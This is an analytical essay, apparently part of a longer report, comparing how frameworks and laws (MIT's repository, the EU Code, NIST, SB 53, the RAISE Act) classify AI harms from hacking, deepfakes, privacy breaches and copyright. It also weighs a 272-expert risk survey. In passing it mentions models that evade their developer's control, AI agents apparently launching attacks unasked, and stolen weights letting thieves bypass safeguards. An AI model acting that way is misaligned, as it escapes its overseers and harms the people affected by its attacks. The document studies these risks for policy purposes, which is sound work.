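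### Testing the five reasons

Asking whether a computer system was attacked distinguishes hacking fairly well from deepfakes and copyright disputes. A worm that encrypts a hospital's files stops the hospital from working, while making a deepfake of an actor or training a model on a novel without the author's permission leaves every computer working. The test works much less well for privacy breaches. Security specialists list three properties of a system that an attack can damage: confidentiality, integrity (nobody has tampered with the system) and availability (it works when people need it). An intruder who copies patients' records violates confidentiality, and so both attacks a system and breaches the patients' privacy. Other privacy breaches involve no intruder, as when a chatbot repeats personal details from its training data.

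These harms are better distinguished by how their losses combine than by the number of victims, since one leak can expose millions of people and one training run can copy millions of works. If a shop leaks a million customers' addresses, each customer loses about as much as if only their own address had leaked. Hospitals are different because they depend on one another in an emergency. Suppose a city has five hospitals of equal size, each able to take 25% more patients. If one closes, the other four have just enough room for its patients. If two close, the remaining three can take only 75% of one hospital's patients, which leaves the equivalent of 1.25 hospitals' patients with nowhere to go. If three close, that rises to 2.5 hospitals' patients.

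Harm that spreads in this way is systemic, but most break-ins affect only one organisation. The harm from deepfakes can also compound, since people who have seen many fakes may stop believing genuine recordings.

The claim that damage from hacking is harder to undo is the weakest of the five. A company with good backups can restore encrypted files within days, but nobody can make a leaked diagnosis secret again. Copies of a fake sexual image may also circulate for years after a court orders its removal. Hacking does irreversible harm mainly through its consequences, as when a patient dies because a hospital's computers are down.

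A stronger argument is that victims of hacking are harder to compensate than victims of deepfakes or copyright infringement. The person shown in a deepfake is an obvious victim, and the law can offer a direct remedy. America's Take It Down Act of 2025 requires online platforms to remove an intimate image, real or fake, within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it shows. Copyright owners can sell a licence or sue. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle a case about pirated copies.

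By contrast, nobody can identify the Medicare patients who would have survived without the ransomware attacks of 2016 to 2021, because the estimate of 42 to 67 deaths comes from comparing death rates. The difference is one of degree, since some victims of hacking are obvious, such as a company whose files are locked, and some victims of privacy breaches may never learn which thief used their leaked address.

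Lawmakers can also describe some of these harms precisely before they happen. They can ban publishing fake nude images of real people without their consent, and a developer can train a model to refuse to make them. A similarly simple rule against finding software flaws would ban useful work, such as testing requested by the software's owner. The consequences of hacking are also hard to predict, since exploiting the same flaw may have no effect or shut down a shipping port. But nobody can say in advance how far convincing fakes will reduce trust in genuine recordings.

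The case for a separate category is therefore strongest for attacks that stop services many people depend on. These attacks are a minority of all hacking, and the case is much weaker when an intruder only steals personal data.

### How existing schemes draw the line

Researchers at MIT built the AI Risk Repository by sorting 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks into 24 categories. Bengio and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report* groups risks broadly into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. In 2024, NIST, the US standards institute, listed 12 risks from generative AI. The EU published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act set duties for developers of the most capable models.

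| Scheme | Hacking | Deepfakes | Privacy | Copyright |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT Repository | Malicious use, in one category with weapons | Malicious use, mainly with fraud | Grouped with attacks on AI systems | No category of its own |
| *International AI Safety Report*, 2026 | Malicious use | Malicious use | Left out | Left out |
| NIST's list | Information security | Split between several entries | Its own entry | Part of intellectual property |
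| EU Code of Practice | One of four named systemic risks | Not among the four | Not among the four | A separate chapter |
| California's SB 53 | Only very large incidents | Only as part of a very large crime | Not covered as such | Not covered |

The schemes differ most in how closely they link hacking to deepfakes. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists impersonation and humiliating sexual imagery under fraud, next to cyberattacks. The EU's Code groups cyber offence with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control over AI, and harmful manipulation. Both choices are reasonable. MIT's scheme groups these risks by who causes them, and criminals commit both fraud and cyberattacks. The Code focuses on dangers expected particularly from the most capable models, whereas a much weaker model can make a convincing fake.

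Intellectual property is hard to classify in MIT's scheme. The theft of a trade secret belongs under privacy, which includes the loss of confidential intellectual property, but a dispute over novels in training data fits better under "devaluation of human effort". Attacks that AI agents launch without being asked are also hard to classify. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) places a harm under weapons and cyberattacks if it requires a human to use AI as a weapon, and under "dangerous capabilities" if it could equally come from misuse, misalignment or an accident. The attack on Hugging Face therefore does not fit under weapons and cyberattacks.

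The first full edition of the International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al., 2025) classed privacy and copyright as systemic risks, along with job losses and environmental damage. It used "systemic" to mean the effects of AI's wide use across society, not harm that spreads from one service to another. It classed hacking as malicious use, although a worm can spread that way.

The EU's distinction is also less strict than the separate chapters of its Code suggest. The copyright chapter applies to all developers of general-purpose models, while the safety chapter applies only to those whose models pose systemic risks. Developers covered by the safety chapter must always assess the four named risks and also look for others. The Code's examples include risks to privacy and risks from intimate images made without consent. A privacy harm can therefore count as systemic if it is serious and widespread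 enough.

California draws its line mainly by size. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must also play one of three roles:

- It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
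- It evades the control of its developer or user.
- It acts without meaningful human oversight, and what it does is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

This definition does not match the usual categories. A theft of more than $1 billion by an unsupervised agent using cloned voices would meet it. An AI-assisted attack that shut down a region's hospitals might not, however many people died, if a gang directed it closely. The definition also counts only the harm from a single incident. The American ransomware deaths were spread over 74 attacks, so probably none came close to 50 deaths.

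New York's legislature first set the RAISE Act's threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The governor signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. Both states deal with everyday deepfakes and data breaches through other laws, so leaving them out of these two does not mean they are unimportant.

### What 272 experts thought

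Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries using MIT's 24 categories. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. The survey had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. Participants rated only risks they said they knew about, except in a question about their greatest concerns. Of the 272, 84 claimed expertise in weapons and cyberattacks, 93 in fraud and 106 in privacy.

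For each risk, participants divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this twice, first assuming that governments and companies would add no new measures against AI risks, and then assuming that they would make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce them.

The scale published by MIT FutureTech, which ran the survey with the University of Queensland, defined catastrophic harm as more than a million deaths, a financial loss of at least $100 billion, or comparable harm in one of eight other areas. For privacy, this meant a total surveillance state or a global loss of privacy. Participants were to use the highest level if a risk could cause several types of harm.

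On average, participants estimated a 21% chance that weapons and cyberattacks would cause a catastrophe by 2030 without new measures, and a 12% chance with them. Four other risks stayed above 10% even with new measures: dangerous capabilities, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power. Privacy and fraud were not among these five, but no risk fell below 5%, so each averaged between 5% and 10%. The gap is smaller than one might expect from laws that cover hacking as a potential catastrophe but leave out ordinary privacy breaches.

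Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts* quotes Peter Slattery, a co-author of the survey, on why cyberattacks ranked so high. Slattery points out that AI is especially good at coding and that most modern infrastructure depends on software.

However, the 12% covers hacking together with biological, nuclear and autonomous weapons, and the survey did not ask about each separately. GovAI's figures for destructive worms allow a rough estimate of how much the rest of the category might have to contribute. A 4.2% chance of a major worm each year comes to about 19% over five years. If the damage is equally likely to fall anywhere in GovAI's range of $10 billion to $150 billion on a logarithmic scale, about 15% of such worms would cost more than $100 billion. The chance of a worm that costly is therefore about 3% over five years, before counting any help from new AI.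 Other cyberattacks, other weapons and better AI would have to add a great deal to reach 21%, unless the experts were too pessimistic.

The comparison with fraud has a different problem, because the question asked about harm over five years and did not say that it had to come from one event. Fraud that cost $20 billion a year would reach $100 billion in that time, even if no victim lost more than a few thousand dollars. One participant, writing about false information, treated $20 billion as the catastrophic level. NotPetya, at about $10 billion, would rank one level lower, as "severe". Someone could therefore rate fraud above NotPetya, although NotPetya did its damage much faster.

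The participants may also have been more worried than other experts, because many had volunteered and they rated the risks in their own fields. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often give much higher probabilities for extreme outcomes than people with a record of accurate forecasts. They consider the results broadly consistent with forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten, but by that standard 2% and 20% would be consistent. But participants answered before Claude Mythos Preview, the break-in at Hugging Face and the attacks of autumn 2026, any of which might have raised their estimates for hacking.

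The fall from 21% to 12% is also hard to interpret. Participants may have thought that hacking and weapons were relatively easy to address, or the figure may have fallen so far partly because it started so high. The survey described the measures only briefly, so participants may also have imagined different ones.

The estimates also cannot be added together. Participants gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe without new measures. If 18 risks of exactly 10% were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸), but it would be only 10% if a single disaster caused all of them. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports that the researchers warn against combining the figures because the categories overlap.

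Some news coverage made the results sound more certain and deadlier than they were. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* opens with a one-in-five chance that AI will acquire dangerous weapons abilities or do harm that "could kill millions". But a $100 billion loss with no deaths would also have met the survey's definition. Slattery told Burnham that the researchers were not saying these things would definitely happen. The survey is better evidence of what specialists worry about than of how often catastrophes will occur.

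### Cases that belong in more than one category

In 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup sent criminals about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of senior colleagues. The criminals committed this fraud without breaking into Arup's computers. In 2023, criminals got into the network of the casino company MGM Resorts, reportedly by impersonating an employee in a call to its help desk. MGM put the cost at about $100 million. There is no public evidence that the caller used a cloned voice, but a similar caller could use one today.

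Such an attack would begin as a deepfake and become a hack within minutes. A law requiring labels on fake recordings would not stop it, because criminals would not add the label. A help desk that called the employee back on a known number might stop it, and the same check might have saved Arup's money. Prevention therefore depends less on whether the voice is fake than on what a caller can do with a voice alone. The categories still matter after an attack, because the employee whose voice the criminals copied has a different complaint from the company whose network they hacked.

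A theft of medical records can breach privacy with or without disrupting services. In 2020 a blackmailer threatened to publish the therapy notes of about 33,000 patients of Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy provider, unless the patients paid. The theft itself did not stop any therapy, but the patients could never make their notes secret again. The 2024 ransomware attack on Change Healthcare, which handles payments for much of the American health system, exposed the data of about 190 million people and left many pharmacies and clinics unable to process insurance claims. AI played no known part in either case.

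Vastaamo was mainly a breach of privacy, while Change Healthcare was also a systemic failure. By the number of people affected, the Vastaamo theft would be "substantial" on the MIT survey's scale and the Change Healthcare theft "severe". That ranking doesn't reflect how sensitive the data is, though leaked therapy notes can do far more damage than a leaked billing address.

Even a very large data theft would not meet the survey's definition of a privacy catastrophe. One participant thought a catastrophe was possible but rare, because someone would have to link data from several sectors and exploit it over a long period. AI could make that linking easier, so a series of separate thefts might together do harm that none would do alone.

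The theft of a model's parameters is the hardest case to classify. It resembles an ordinary theft of intellectual property in that it has one obvious victim, the model's owner, who can call the police or sue. But the thief can also get round the model's safeguards, as with an open-weight model, and pass copies to others. The WannaCry and NotPetya attacks, which used exploits leaked from the NSA, show how badly the loss of a secret tool can hurt people outside the organisation that owned it.

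A developer may spend too little on preventing such a theft because it would bear only part of the loss. Suppose a theft has a 1% chance of happening and would cost the developer $1 billion in sales and everyone else $10 billion in damage from attacks. The developer's expected loss is $10 million, so if it counts only its own losses, it should spend no more than that to remove the risk. But the combined expected loss is $110 million, so spending up to that amount would be worthwhile for society as a whole.

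Existing schemes cover this only in part. NIST lists the theft of parameters under information security, together with AI that makes hacking easier. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they protect the parameters of unreleased models. But under that law a theft is a reportable "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or injury, which may happen months after the last chance to contain the theft.

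Whether a model was stolen also has little bearing on how dangerous it is. If a developer publishes a model's parameters, attackers can use that model in the same way as an equally capable stolen one.

### The case for putting everyday harms first

Some people object that worrying about rare disasters draws attention away from harms that are already common. One participant in the MIT survey was most concerned about biased decisions, personalised misinformation and AI-enabled fraud, because they were already happening and did not depend on speculative breakthroughs. Calling such harms "narrow" can also make them sound minor, although a fake sexual image or the loss of one's savings to a voice-cloning scam can ruin a person's life.

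The available figures partly support this objection. In 2024, Americans reported about $16.6 billion in internet crime losses to the FBI, mostly from fraud. By comparison, if AI let many more individual hackers develop elite exploits, the expected damage from worms would be about $2.3 billion a year (a 5.8% chance of a $40 billion loss). The comparison is rough, because much of the fraud involved no AI and hacking does harm in many ways besides worms. But it gives no reason to think that deepfakes and fraud matter less on average.

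Average losses don't show how suddenly the harm occurs. A country can absorb a steady loss of $2.3 billion a year more easily than a loss of $40 billion in a week, especially if hospitals and payment systems fail at the same time. The objection is also weaker now for hacking in general, because AI-assisted break-ins were common too by late 2026. It still applies to the largest hypothetical attacks, for which there is little direct evidence.

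These harms also call for largely different remedies, so work on one need not hold back work on the others. Patches and backups help protect a hospital from having its files locked, a right to removal helps someone whose face appears in a fake video, and copyright disputes need rules on licences and payment. Different people would also do much of the work. Participants in the MIT survey generally gave developers of general-purpose AI and governments the most responsibility. On privacy, however, one participant argued that responsibility should lie mainly with the organisations that put AI into their products, since they decide which data to collect and how long to keep it.

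Regulators have limited staff and legislatures have limited time, so work on one kind of harm can displace work on another. In those cases it is more useful to compare particular measures than whole categories of harm. A rule requiring banks to check unusual payments may prevent more or less harm than another test of a model's hacking skills, depending on what each would cost and change. Some measures help with both kinds of harm. For example, if an organisation deletes records it no longer needs, there is less for an intruder to steal and less for the organisation's own AI systems to reveal.
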